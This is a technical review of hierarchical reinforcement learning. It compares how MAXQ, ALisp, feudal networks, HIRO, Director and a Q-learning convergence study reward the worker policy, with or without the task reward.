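A worker that ignores the exit value depends heavily on how the programmer defines success. Dietterich gives an example in the same maze. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right room counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, a seemingly natural definition because it resembles the one for the left room. A robot that has just come through the upper door is two moves from the goal but only one from the left room, so the worker turns back to complete its subtask. The manager then assigns the subtask of leaving the left room, the worker leaves by the nearest door, and the loop repeats forever. The same happens from all but a few cells near the goal.

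Counting only the goal as success fixes this. If leaving the room carries a penalty of −100, turning back is worth −101 and going on to the goal is worth −2. Dietterich warns that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

MAXQ was tested in a large maze of hallways and intersections designed by Ron Parr. One subtask was to leave a hallway by entering a different intersection from the one where the robot started. Without the condition that the intersection be different, the worker would always have preferred to take one step back. MAXQ needs this careful definition of success, but Parr's own method doesn't, because it learns each subtask's policy as part of the whole task. The exit value then reflects that stepping back brings the robot no closer to the final goal.

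### The case for leaving the worker ignorant

The policy that leaves the left room by the nearest door works whether the goal is at the top or the bottom, though it isn't the best policy for either. Dietterich calls such a policy context-free because it depends only on the robot's position, and he considers this worth the loss of optimality. A worker that chose its door by exit value would have to know where the goal was. If the goal could be in any of 20 places, the worker's table of values could grow twentyfold, and it would have to learn the entries for each place.

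Dayan and Hinton accepted a similar loss when they gave up workers that could usefully bypass their managers. In the taxi task, Dietterich counts how many fewer values must be stored when workers ignore information they don't need. A worker that drives to a given location doesn't need to know where the passenger is or wants to go, which cuts the table for driving from 8,000 values to 400. With similar savings elsewhere, the whole hierarchy needs 632 values, compared with 3,000 for a flat learner. Without these savings, the hierarchy would need 14,000. Dietterich's shorter paper, *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gives five conditions under which a subtask can safely ignore part of the state, and proves that the learning algorithm still converges to a recursively optimal policy.

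Sometimes the designer must also withhold from the worker part of the reward that arrives during the subtask. Suppose the taxi receives a penalty of 20 if it runs out of fuel before the delivery. A worker that doesn't observe the fuel level can't predict when this penalty will come, so its value estimates become inconsistent. Dietterich solves this by dividing the task reward by hand. The worker receives the penalty for each move, but only the top-level manager receives the fuel penalty and decides when to refuel.

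Dietterich tested MAXQ on a taxi task with unreliable steering, averaging over 100 runs. With state abstraction, MAXQ reached the best performance the hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as flat Q-learning needed. Without abstraction, it converged more slowly than flat Q-learning. This is good evidence for letting workers ignore irrelevant state, but it doesn't measure what a worker loses by ignoring the exit value, because each taxi subtask has only one place to end and the exit value would not change how the worker should carry it out.

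The flat learner eventually did better in this test. The passenger sometimes changed destination after setting off, and the worker kept driving to the old one until its subtask ended. Dietterich removed this disadvantage by gradually shortening the time before control returned to the manager, until the manager chose again after every step. MAXQ then also reached optimal performance, with no change to the worker's reward. On a 10×10 navigation task, the same procedure still left the hierarchy about one move per trip behind the flat learner. It would not help in the two-room maze, where the manager would just keep choosing the subtask of leaving the room.

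Hiding what comes next from a worker is less helpful in Parr's maze, because every feature of the state is relevant there. MAXQ needed 52,043 values, while a flat learner needed fewer than 16,704, though MAXQ still learned about ten times faster. But Dietterich thought that his hand-written policy for the maze, which used the context of each subtask, was surely better than any recursively optimal one.

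### Adding the exit value back

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reply that a worker can ignore irrelevant state and still be part of a hierarchically optimal policy. Their system, ALisp, is a version of the programming language Lisp in which the programmer leaves some choices open and the learner fills them in. A subroutine plays the part of the worker, and the code that calls it plays the part of the manager. ALisp estimates the value of each choice inside a subroutine as a sum of three terms:

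value of a choice = reward while carrying it out + reward from then until the subroutine ends + reward after the subroutine ends

MAXQ's worker has values for the current action and the rest of the subtask, plus whatever pseudo-reward the programmer supplied. ALisp also learns the value of what happens after the subtask ends. In the two-room maze, adding the three values gives −1 − 4 − 2 = −7 for a first step from the starting cell towards the upper door, and −1 − 2 − 6 = −9 for a first step towards the lower door. The subroutine therefore takes the upper door, and the programmer doesn't have to guess the exit values in advance. Reward-respecting subtasks, a later family of methods, also combine the task reward with a value for the state in which the subtask stops.

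The third term is hard to learn. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) point out in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* that it covers all the reward the system will earn after the subroutine ends, so it can depend on almost every variable in the environment. For a taxi that serves one passenger after another, it includes the fares of all future passengers. The number of values to learn grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten more yes-or-no variables would make a full table 1,024 times larger.

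They measured the benefit of the exit term on a 6×6 grid with two passengers and 15,552 states, averaging over ten runs. Unlike Dietterich's taxi experiment, this one tests what a worker loses without that term. The taxi has to choose whom to serve, and the choice determines where it will be afterwards. In this task, a learner without the exit term settled on a slightly worse policy than the learners that had one. It accepted well-paying passengers bound for remote places too readily, because it ignored how ending up there would affect its later rewards.

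Marthi and colleagues then propose a less demanding way to provide the exit value. The worker learns the exit distribution, which gives the probability of each final state after each choice. When the manager calls the worker, it passes down a value for each of those states, and the worker averages the values, weighted by their probabilities. If a first step north led to the upper exit with probability 0.9 and the lower exit with probability 0.1, its expected exit value would be 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−6) = −2.4. The worker can therefore account for the rest of the task without learning the exit values itself.

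The worker often needs to see only a few variables. If every choice leads to the same final state, the exit value adds the same amount to each choice, so the worker can leave it out. A taxi driving to a fixed location meets this condition until the designer adds fuel to the state, because different routes can leave different amounts of fuel. More generally, the worker can ignore a variable if its choices don't affect that variable and the variable adds a separate amount to later reward. For example, share prices affect the future wealth of a taxi driver who owns shares, but the driver can ignore them when choosing a route.

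Marthi and colleagues added a traffic variable of this kind, which set the taxi's tolls. A learner that took the variable's irrelevance into account learned as quickly as before, while one without this information struggled to choose passengers reliably. ALisp also depends on prior knowledge, because the designer has to know what influences what to tell the system which variables it may ignore. MAXQ instead requires an estimate of how much each ending is worth.

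The separation fails when the worker's later choices depend on the variable it is meant to ignore. Marthi and colleagues describe a taxi approaching a fork between a safe, slow road and a fast mountain road with cliffs. If traffic builds up before the taxi gets there, the risk of the mountain road may be worth taking to avoid a toll. Traffic doesn't affect how the taxi moves, but it affects which road the worker will choose, so the worker can't predict when and where the subtask is likely to end without knowing the traffic. Marthi and colleagues see no way to keep the distribution over these exits both exact and compact in such cases. They sketch an approximation but don't test it.

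## What did feudal networks gain by letting the worker see the task reward?

MAXQ and ALisp rely on a programmer to divide up the task. Feudal networks, which Vezhnevets and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2017, learn their own subgoals from only a game's screen images and score. They keep Dayan and Hinton's division into manager and worker but drop reward hiding.

### Goals as directions

A neural network shared by both levels turns each screen image into a list of numbers. The manager uses this list to compute its own version of the state, a point in a space with learned, unlabeled dimensions. The manager's goal is a direction in this space, an arrow of length 1. Vezhnevets and colleagues reasoned that a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and that one direction, such as swimming up for air in a submarine game, can be useful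 in many situations.

The manager learns by comparing each goal with the movement of the state over the next ten steps:

change in goal ∝ advantage × gradient of cos(sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ, gₜ)

Here sₜ is the manager's state at step t and gₜ is its goal. The cosine is 1 if the state moved in the goal's direction, 0 if it moved at right angles to it and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The advantage is the task return minus the manager's forecast of it. For example, if the goal was (1, 0) in a two-dimensional space and the state moved by (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6. The update then turns the goal towards the direction of the actual movement, (0.6, 0.8), if the return was better than forecast, and away from it if the return was worse.

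This rule assumes that the worker goes roughly where the manager sends it. If the worker's movements scatter around the goal in a particular symmetric pattern, the rule is the correct policy gradient for a manager that chooses where the state goes next. The subgoal reward is meant to make this assumption true over time.

In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a higher level learned only when the levels below had carried out their orders. Feudal networks have no such check. If the worker ignores its goal and does well, the manager learns to set goals that match what the worker has just done. So goals and movements can agree closely either because the worker follows the manager or because the manager has learned to describe the worker.

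### The worker's two rewards

The subgoal reward uses the same cosine, averaged over the last ten goals:

subgoal reward at step t = average over i = 1 to 10 of cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

The worker is judged at every step on how closely the direction it has moved since each of those goals was set matches that goal's direction. A small movement in the right direction therefore earns as much as a large one.

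The worker learns to maximise the mixed return

R + αRᴵ

where R comes from the task reward and Rᴵ from the subgoal reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a "softer approach" than concealing the task reward completely. They give no theoretical argument for it. They introduce it as what they do in practice, and their justification is an experiment in which a worker without the task reward did worse.

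The survey by Klissarov and colleagues misreports this objective by giving the cosine term as the worker's whole reward, which would make feudal networks an example of reward hiding. That formula describes the worker in the comparison experiment, not the one in the main system.

The worker's discount factor was 0.95 in the main Atari runs, so a reward 100 steps away keeps only 0.6% of its value, compared with 37% for a manager with a discount factor of 0.99. The worker therefore has little incentive to pursue distant task rewards, even though it receives them.

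### A goal the worker cannot switch off

Jameson had to add a training term to make his worker respond to its manager's plans, whereas feudal networks build the response into the architecture. The system adds up the last ten goals and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, which reduces it to 16 numbers. The worker uses the current image and its memory to produce 16 weights for each action. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding number and adds the products to get a score for the action. The scores determine the probabilities of the actions.

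The matrix has no bias term, which is a constant added regardless of the input. If it had one, the network could set the matrix to zero and pass the worker the same 16 numbers every time, so the manager would have no influence. Because there is no bias, a matrix of zeros makes every score zero, and the worker acts at random. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the goal always influences the final policy.

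However, a goal can influence the worker's actions without the worker following it. Suppose the goal is a single number, +1 for east and −1 for west, and the worker gives the action "east" a weight of 1 and "west" a weight of −1. A goal of +1 then produces scores of 1 and −1, or probabilities of 0.88 for east and 0.12 for west. If the worker learns the opposite weights, the same goal sends it west with a probability of 0.88. The goal affects the action equally in both cases, but only the subgoal reward favours the weights that make the worker follow the goal.

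The guarantee is also weaker if the manager's goals are similar. If they all have a positive component in some direction, the matrix can pick out that component alone. The worker then prefers the same action under every goal, and the goal changes only how strongly it prefers that action. The manager occasionally sends a random direction to encourage exploration, which makes this outcome less likely.

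### What the ablations changed

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Vezhnevets and colleagues ran ablations, versions with one part removed or replaced.

| Version | Worker's reward | How the goals are learned |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Task and subgoal | From the directions that led to high returns |
| Purely feudal | Subgoal only | As in the full system |
| Non-feudal | Task only | From the worker's own gradients |
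| Standard policy gradient | Task and subgoal | By treating the goal as an ordinary continuous action |
| Absolute goals | Task and subgoal | As in the full system, but each goal is a point to reach |

The full system did best and the purely feudal version came second. The other three worked to some degree but were clearly worse. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that letting the worker experience the task reward helps.

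The comparison between the full and purely feudal versions supports this because it changes only the worker's reward, but it doesn't show why the task reward helps. A direction held over ten steps may be too coarse to teach the worker when to dodge an enemy, which the task reward can do. The task reward may also make up for poor goals early in training, when directions in the learned space don't yet correspond to anything useful. And because both levels share the network that processes the images, training the worker on the task reward might also improve the image features the manager uses.

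The non-feudal version's poor result is harder to interpret because it could come from either of two changes. This version removes the subgoal reward, and it also trains the goals through the worker, so the goals no longer have to be meaningful directions. A separate experiment on the subgoal weight includes a cleaner test, in which setting α = 0 removes the subgoal reward without changing the manager's learning rule.

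The paper also compares feudal networks with the option-critic architecture, whose sub-policies all learn from the task reward alone. After 200 million training steps, the feudal system scored about the same on Seaquest, twice as much on Ms. Pacman, over three times as much on Zaxxon and over 20 times as much on Asterix. These differences are weak evidence of how the worker's reward affects performance, because the option-critic results came from an earlier paper and were close to those of DQN, a flat learner that Vezhnevets and colleagues consider much weaker than their own flat baseline.

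### How much the subgoal reward weighed

To test the subgoal weight α, Vezhnevets and colleagues varied only α, between 0 and 1, and plotted each agent's score after 200 million steps. They fixed the learning rate and the entropy penalty, a term that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. Scores clearly rose with α on Gravitar and Amidar, but on other games the best value could be below 1.

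The results for Gravitar and Amidar are the paper's best evidence that the subgoal reward itself helps, since the manager learned in the same way at every α. But a larger α also increases the worker's total reward while the entropy penalty stays the same size. The penalty then matters relatively less, so part of the gain may come from a policy that acts less randomly.

The experiments only test α up to 1, where both rewards have the same nominal weight. The purely feudal version corresponds to an infinite α, and the experiments include nothing in between. On the two games where scores rose towards α = 1, the best weight may well be higher, and a system using that weight might do better than either version tested.

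Even with α below 1, the subgoal reward can outweigh the task reward, because it arrives at every step, while the clipped task reward is 0 at most steps of many games. Suppose a worker can collect a task reward of 1 immediately, but only by a detour that lowers its subgoal reward by 0.5 for ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, the detour lowers its subgoal return by about 4.0 before weighting by α. Skipping the detour therefore gives the worker more total reward whenever α exceeds about 0.25, as it does over three-quarters of its range. In a game with a point at almost every step, the same α would give the task reward far more influence.

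### Is the worker doing the manager's job?

A worker that receives the task reward could learn to play the game by itself. The manager's goals would then add little, even if the system as a whole scored well. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection when introducing Director, whose worker never receives the task reward in its standard version. They write that earlier attempts to learn hierarchies from sparse rewards, such as feudal networks, had limited success and required giving the lower level the task reward, which makes the benefit of the higher level questionable. They add that feudal networks showed no clear benefit over a flat baseline.

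The flat baseline was a recurrent network, which has a memory, with about as many parameters as the feudal system. Its results against the feudal system depend heavily on the game:

- On Montezuma's Revenge, the feudal system solved the first room within 200 million steps and eventually scored up to 2,600. The flat agent needed over 300 million steps to reach the 400 points that solving the room is worth, and stayed there until about 900 million.
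- On Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, which require long-term reasoning, the feudal system with a manager discount factor of 0.99 was far ahead of every other agent. On Enduro, where a car has to accelerate and steer for a long time before it earns anything, the flat agents failed completely.
- On Hero and Space Invaders, all agents did equally well.
- On Seaquest, Breakout and Alien, a flat agent did best.

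These results contradict the claim of no clear benefit, at least for games with delayed rewards. However, the curves show how each method performs with favourable settings rather than how it usually performs, because Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 agents with random settings for each method and plotted the average of the five with the best final scores.

A higher score doesn't prove that the manager caused the improvement, because the feudal system also has an unusual memory that lets it train on sequences of 400 steps, compared with 40 for the standard flat agent. But when Vezhnevets and colleagues gave a flat agent that memory and the longer sequences, it generally did worse than both the feudal system and the standard flat agent, so the memory alone doesn't explain the gains.

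The purely feudal version answers part of the objection. Its worker receives no task reward, so that reward can affect its actions only through the manager's goals. This version came second among those tested, so the manager can evidently steer a worker, and giving the worker the task reward helped but was not strictly required. It is unclear from the description of the ablations whether this version also beat the flat agent, which would have been a stronger answer.

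Runs with different discount factors suggest that the manager still matters when the worker gets the task reward. The worker's discount factor stayed at 0.95 and only the manager's changed. On Frostbite, the feudal system with the manager at 0.95 scored seven times as much as any other agent, including the same system with the manager at 0.99. On Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, the manager at 0.99 did much better. If the worker had been ignoring the manager, changing the manager's discount factor should have made little difference. Surprisingly, the manager that did best on Frostbite had the same discount factor as the worker, so its contribution there can't have been a longer horizon.

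This fits another ablation, in which the manager looked only one step ahead instead of ten. Performance fell, but by less than in the other ablations. Vezhnevets and colleagues take this to mean that the manager captures something useful about the game even at the worker's timescale. It also means that planning over longer stretches than the worker, the usual argument for having a manager, accounts for only part of the gain.

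The manager's goals are weaker evidence. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, they pointed towards sensible waypoints. Two of these, the ladder and the key, were roughly where earlier researchers had placed subgoals by hand. But the manager's learning rule would also produce such goals if the worker had found the route by itself and the manager had learned to describe it. A test on Seaquest is more informative because it gave the worker one recorded goal for a whole episode, which separates the goal from the worker's own success.

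*Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a related system that gives the objection some support. Dilokthanakul, Kaplanis and colleagues later found that a flat agent trained with a shaped reward could match their hierarchical agent on Montezuma's Revenge, and they reported this as a correction in the notes to their code. In that system, the extra reward seems to have mattered more than the division into levels. Nobody can run exactly the same check on feudal networks, because the cosine reward needs a goal to compare the movement with. A close substitute would be to give the worker random directions, each held for ten steps, and see how much of the gain remains.

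The purely feudal version, the effect of α on two games and the effect of the manager's discount factor all suggest that the manager contributed, so the objection goes too far if it means that the manager did nothing. But the objection is right that the full system's score can't show how much the manager contributed on a given game, and on the games where the flat agent won, there is no gain to attribute to the manager.

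### Attempts to reproduce the system

Nachum and colleagues ran the most substantial independent test in 2018. No official code for feudal networks was available, so they built three of the main design choices into their own system, HIRO, first one at a time and then together. They left out the special memory because their tasks didn't need it. A simulated four-legged robot had to gather apples and avoid bombs, walk through a maze, push a block out of its way, and push a block into a chasm to cross it. The table gives the average over ten runs of 10 million steps each, measured as apples minus bombs for the first task and success rate for the others.

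| System | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With learned goal space | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With feudal manager update | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With cosine reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With all three | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The design did poorly here, but the comparison doesn't directly test the mixed reward. HIRO's worker receives only the subgoal reward, so the last row of the table approximates the purely feudal version. The tasks were also new, the learning algorithm was different, and the modifications were only analogous to the originals.

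The learned goal space was the most damaging of the three changes. HIRO describes its goals in terms of the robot's position and joints, so the worker gets a meaningful reward from the first step. In a learned space, the directions mean little until training has shaped the space. A worker that also received the task reward could have learned from that in the meantime, if it found any. This would explain why adding the task reward helped feudal networks, but Nachum and colleagues didn't try adding it.

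In *feudalnets-pytorch*, a smaller re-creation, lweitkamp reports one run each on Pong and Breakout and mentions that the model takes a lot of compute to run. These two runs can show that the code learns, but not which of the worker's rewards is responsible.

The later *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses a mixed reward, adding the task reward to the average subgoal reward at each level of its hierarchy. In a clustering task where each goal is a definite label, the subgoal reward runs from −0.01 to 0.01, so a worker receives a small negative reward for disobeying. In robot-control tasks where the goals are unlabelled vectors, as in feudal networks, it runs from 0 to 2. The paper shifts the range so that lower levels do not receive a negative reward for failing to follow commands early in learning.

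## How well do later systems do when the worker never sees the task reward?

Feudal networks dropped reward hiding in 2017. Nachum and colleagues returned to it a year later in HIRO, and several later systems also train their workers without the task reward. Part of the appeal was that a worker with a fixed objective that excludes the task reward can keep learning from old data.

### A worker that can reuse old data

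At each step, HIRO's worker receives minus its distance from the state that the manager commanded:

subgoal reward = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

Here sₜ is the state before the step, gₜ is the commanded change and sₜ₊₁ is the state after the step. Suppose the robot stands at (0, 0) and the goal is (4, 3). If the robot moves to (1, 0), it is still 3 short in each direction, so the reward is −√18, or about −4.2. The system then rewrites the goal as (3, 3), which keeps the target in the same place while the robot moves.

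HIRO stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly, whereas many learning methods discard their data after each update because the data show what an earlier policy did. This reuse let simulated robots learn from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time. Each of the worker's records holds the state, goal, action, reward, next state and next goal. A fixed formula computes the reward from the states and the goal, so the reward stays correct however much either policy has changed since. The next goal is always the old target measured from the new position, even if the manager was about to choose another one. The worker therefore learns the value of each action as if its current goal would last, and that value doesn't depend on the manager's policy.

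The manager's records go out of date as the worker changes. A goal that once made the robot walk north may later make it walk east. HIRO corrects for this by replacing the goal in an old record with one that would probably make the current worker take the recorded actions. It tests ten candidates: the original goal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change.

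Adding the task reward would make only some of the worker's data go out of date. The reward the environment gave for an action stays correct, but the exit value doesn't, because it depends on the manager's later orders, which change as the manager learns. A worker that counted the task reward only up to its deadline could therefore still learn from old records. The need to reuse data is a reason to withhold the exit value, but not to reject every mixed reward. Nachum and colleagues did not try a mixed reward, so their results show how well a goal-only worker can do, but not how it compares with one that also receives the task reward.

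Hafner and colleagues also point out that HIRO had help in the mazes. It received the coordinates of the robot and the target, and trained with a reward for closeness to randomly placed targets. The manager therefore received task reward often, which makes useful subgoals much easier to find.

### How Director commands its worker

Director works without that help. It learns from camera images and can do so even when the task reward arrives only at the goal. Its first component is a world model, a set of neural networks that compress what the agent has observed into a state of 1,024 numbers and predict how that state will change. Director trains the world model on stored data. The manager and worker then train on 16-step sequences that the model generates using their current policies.

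Because this practice data is always fresh, HIRO's reason for a goal-only worker doesn't apply to Director. Hafner and colleagues kept the task reward from the worker because they wanted to show that a manager and a worker can succeed together in many environments when the worker learns only to reach goals.

The manager sets a new goal every 8 steps. Choosing the goal's 1,024 numbers directly would be difficult, so another network learns to compress each state into a code of eight symbols with eight possible values each, which allows about 16.8 million codes. The manager picks a code, and the network expands it into a full state, which becomes the worker's goal. A goal can be much more than 8 steps away, and the manager often learns to choose the most distant goals that the worker can reach.

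The manager's objective is the task return, weighted 1.0, plus an exploration return, weighted 0.1. The exploration reward is high in states that the compression network reconstructs badly, which are usually states the agent has rarely visited. Without the exploration reward, the agent could keep returning to familiar states, because the worker has practised reaching them.

The worker's reward measures how closely the current state s matches the goal g. Hafner and colleagues call it max-cosine, and it is equivalent to

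subgoal reward = cos(g, s) × (shorter length ÷ longer length)

where the lengths are those of g and s as arrows from the origin. Take the goal (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The state (6, 8) lies in the same direction but is twice as long, so it earns 0.5. The state (5, 0) has the right length but a cosine of 0.6, so it earns 0.6. Only the goal itself earns 1. An ordinary cosine would also give 1 to (6, 8) and to (0.3, 0.4). Hafner and colleagues avoided it because it encourages the worker to stay near the origin, from where a small movement is enough to match the direction of any goal.

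The form of the subgoal reward affects any comparison with a mixed worker, because a poor one leaves more for the task reward to correct. Director did substantially worse when Hafner and colleagues substituted a distance reward like HIRO's, but worked well with two other rewards that, like max-cosine, multiply the goal and the state together. Hafner and colleagues suggest that such rewards let the manager mark parts of the state as irrelevant by setting them to 0, whereas a distance reward makes the worker match the zeros too. This explanation fits the two alternatives better than it fits max-cosine, the reward Director uses. With the goal (1, 0), both alternatives give the states (1, 0) and (1, 1) the same reward of 1, but max-cosine gives the second state only 0.5.

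Like HIRO, Director estimates the worker's later rewards as if the current goal would never change. This lets the worker make progress towards a goal it can't reach in 8 steps. It also makes the worker ignore the manager's next order and the exit value.

### Mazes and coloured pads

Hafner and colleagues tested the goal-only version on two sets of tasks with very sparse rewards, running each task five times. In the first set, a four-legged robot controls its joints directly to find an object in a maze. It sees through a camera on its body, and the walls have different colours to help it tell where it is. An episode lasts 3,000 steps, or one minute of simulated time, during which the manager sets 375 goals. The robot earns a reward only while it touches the object.

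"Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels" compares Director with two flat agents. Dreamer uses the same kind of world model and learns from the task reward, while Plan2Explore also receives a bonus for exploring. Dreamer succeeded only in the smallest of the four mazes. Plan2Explore made some early progress there but often flipped the robot over. Director learned to reach the object reliably in all four mazes.

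The second set, Pin Pad, removes the difficulty of walking. The agent moves a square around a screen with three to six coloured pads and earns 10 points only when it has stepped on all of them in the right order. The screen shows which pads it has already activated, so the task doesn't test memory. Dreamer sometimes found the order with three pads but never with more. Plan2Explore did well with three, earned some reward with four, struggled with five and failed with six. Director found the right order in every version.

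These results show that a worker can solve difficult tasks without the task reward if the manager explores. Hafner and colleagues also tested giving the exploration bonus to the manager, the worker, both or neither. In the robot maze, Director needed the bonus for the manager, and adding it for the worker hurt performance because the leg movements became too chaotic. The advantage over Dreamer therefore comes from the hierarchy and the exploration bonus together. Plan2Explore partly controls for the bonus, since it weights its own bonus in the same way but measures novelty differently.

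A goal-only worker can also end up pursuing something very close to the task. Hafner and colleagues turned the manager's goals back into images. In Pong, the goals showed a higher score on the display at the top of the screen, and the worker met them by outplaying its opponent. They write that the manager often takes this "hands-off approach" when a task is easy for the worker. In a 3D maze, the goals showed the animation that plays whenever the agent collects the reward object. The worker received no task reward in either environment, but its subgoal was a visible sign of that reward. On such tasks, withholding the reward from the worker changes less than it seems to, because the manager can express the whole task as a single subgoal.

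In other tasks, the manager's goals left more for the worker to work out. For a simulated walking figure, the manager set a forward-leaning pose and a shifting floor pattern as goals, and the worker found the leg movements. In Crafter, a survival game, the manager's goals were to have more wood and stone in the inventory and to have a cave to hide in at night.

### Adding the task reward to Director

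Hafner and colleagues compared the goal-only worker with a mixed one on standard benchmarks, most of which don't require long-term reasoning. The mixed worker's objective weights the subgoal return at 1.0 and the task return at 0.5, which is equivalent to a subgoal weight α of 2 when the task return has a weight of 1.

Director divides each return by a running estimate of its standard deviation before adding the two, so these weights apply to returns measured in standard deviations. A detour that raises the task return by one standard deviation is worthwhile for the worker only if it lowers the subgoal return by less than half a standard deviation.

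The scaling could amplify noise before the agent has found any task reward. Director's policies learn from predicted rewards, which are rarely exactly 0, so the task return would consist entirely of small prediction errors. Dividing these errors by their own standard deviation would magnify them unless the system limits the scaling. A mixed worker of this kind might therefore be noisier early in training than a goal-only worker, even though neither has useful information about the task.

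On 20 visual control tasks and 55 Atari games, the goal-only worker solved a wide range of tasks, and the task reward mattered less than Hafner and colleagues had expected. But the goal-only version still performed worse than Dreamer overall. Adding the task reward closed the gap. The mixed version matched Dreamer on the control tasks, exceeding it on some, and had a higher median human-normalised score on Atari. Human-normalised scores set random play at 0 and a human player at 1 for each game. The median is the score on the middle game, so it doesn't show how far apart the agents were on the others.

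There are two possible explanations for why the gap closed. Hafner and colleagues favour the first, that the task reward lets the worker fill in details too fine for the manager. A manager that sets a new goal only every 8 steps can't time a jump to the exact step, and Hafner and colleagues mention precise timing as a weakness of the fixed interval. A worker with the task reward could learn the timing itself while still going where the manager sends it.

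The second explanation is that the mixed worker largely ignores its goals and plays as a flat agent. Director trains its policies with Dreamer's method and settings, and the two agents use the same kind of world model. A worker that ignored its goals would be very close to Dreamer and should get similar scores, especially on tasks where planning far ahead brings little benefit. Hafner and colleagues' objection to feudal networks therefore applies equally to their own mixed version.

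The mixed version sometimes beat Dreamer, which is some evidence for the first explanation, because a plain flat agent should only have matched Dreamer. But the subgoal reward could have helped even if the manager didn't choose good goals, for instance by making the worker practise reaching more varied states. The success of the goal-only version shows that Director's manager can direct a worker that has no other reward, but a worker that also receives the task reward may learn to respond differently.

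An experiment could separate the two explanations by limiting how far ahead the worker counts the task reward. A worker that only fills in details should need the task reward only until the end of each 8-step subtask, since the manager handles later rewards, while a worker that plays the whole game by itself needs the full return. The experiment would cut the task return at 8 steps for both Dreamer and Director's worker, but leave the full return for Director's manager. It would use tasks where this cut clearly lowers Dreamer's score.

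| Task return the acting policy learns from | Dreamer | Director, if the worker fills in details | Director, if the worker plays as a flat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | high | high | high |
| First 8 steps only | low | high | lower |

A high score in the third column would be strong evidence for the manager, because only the manager would be learning about rewards further ahead. A lower score would be harder to interpret, since some details only lead to reward after more than 8 steps. In that case, the designer could run a second test after training, replacing the manager's goals with goals the manager had set in other episodes. If the mixed worker's score stayed the same, it would not need the manager's choices.

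The answer also affects how much people can learn by watching the goals. Hafner and colleagues suggest that decoding goals into images could help an observer audit failures or intervene. The image shows the state a goal-only worker is trying to reach, but only part of what a mixed worker is pursuing, and perhaps very little of it if the second explanation is right.

### Varying the task reward in a grid world

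Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study a much simpler system whose policies are tables of values. They prove that both levels' estimates stay bounded and converge if the manager's learning rate shrinks toward zero relative to the worker's. The worker then has time to adapt to a manager that hardly changes, while the manager learns as if the worker had already adapted. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and goals, and that the policies never stop exploring but gradually come to choose the action with the highest estimated value.

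The theorem holds for any bounded worker reward, so it covers both a worker rewarded only for reaching its goals and one that also receives some of the task reward. It guarantees that each level ends up with the best policy for its own reward, given the other level's policy, but not that the two together do well on the task. Changing the mix of rewards can change the final pair of policies, so a mix that learns faster won't necessarily end up performing better.

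This system also differs from HIRO and Director in that the worker's return continues after the manager changes the goal, so it includes the rewards for later goals. A goal-only worker can therefore gain by reaching its current goal in a state that makes the next one easy to reach. It could even gain by ending in states where the manager tends to set easy goals, whether or not those goals help with the task. HIRO and Director remove this incentive by valuing each goal as if it would last.

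The version of the paper published in October 2026 includes a direct comparison of worker rewards. The test uses Minigrid's Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent turns or moves forward and earns a task reward for stepping onto a green tile. The manager chooses a tile as the subgoal, and the worker earns a subgoal reward for reaching it. Manenti and Iannelli then add the task reward to the worker's objective with a weight ζ:

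worker reward = subgoal reward + ζ × task reward

When ζ = 0, the worker never sees the task reward, a setup called reward hiding. For any positive ζ, the subgoal weight α is 1/ζ, so a larger ζ puts relatively less weight on following subgoals. Across the values tested, training converged faster with a positive ζ than with ζ = 0.

Their claim is only about speed. They don't report how many runs the comparison used or whether the final policy changed. The final policy may have had little room to improve, since in the 2025 version of the paper a goal-only hierarchy already reached a total reward of 49 per episode with the green tile in the starting room, the same as ordinary Q-learning. They also didn't optimise the other settings, and a faster-learning manager sped up convergence too, up to a point. Part of the gain from ζ might therefore be available without changing the worker's reward.

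The faster learning is easy to explain in a world with one fixed source of reward. Under reward hiding, the system benefits only when the manager picks a useful tile and the worker can reach it. A worker that receives the task reward can find the green tile while pursuing another subgoal and learn to return there. It may then go to the green tile whatever subgoal the manager sets, which would speed up training by making the manager unnecessary. Recording how often the worker reached its subgoals at each ζ would show whether this happened.

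Reward hiding is supposed to make a worker reusable when the task changes, and Manenti and Iannelli's next experiment tests this. They moved the green tile to a different room and retrained a hierarchy whose goal-only worker had already learned with the first tile. This hierarchy converged after about 6,816 episodes, compared with 8,620 for one that started from scratch, and reached a better total reward. They attribute this to the worker's general ability to reach places, which stayed useful after the task changed. A worker with a positive ζ might have kept going to the old tile, but they don't report a transfer test with one. Their comparison of ζ values therefore measures the benefit of the task reward only on a fixed task, and leaves out any harm it might do when the task changes.

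The table summarises these experiments and the earlier test of feudal networks. In each pair of weights, the first applies to the worker's task reward and the second to its subgoal reward.

| Study | Task | Worker's weights | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vezhnevets and colleagues | Atari games | 0 and 1; 1 and α, with α from 0 to 1 | Game score | Mixed worker did better than goal-only worker |
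| Nachum and colleagues | Three navigation tasks with a four-legged robot | 0 and 1 | Success rate | 66% to 99%; no mixed worker for comparison |
| Hafner and colleagues | Four robot mazes and four Pin Pad tasks | 0 and 1 | Task return | Goal-only worker learned all eight; flat agents failed on the harder ones |
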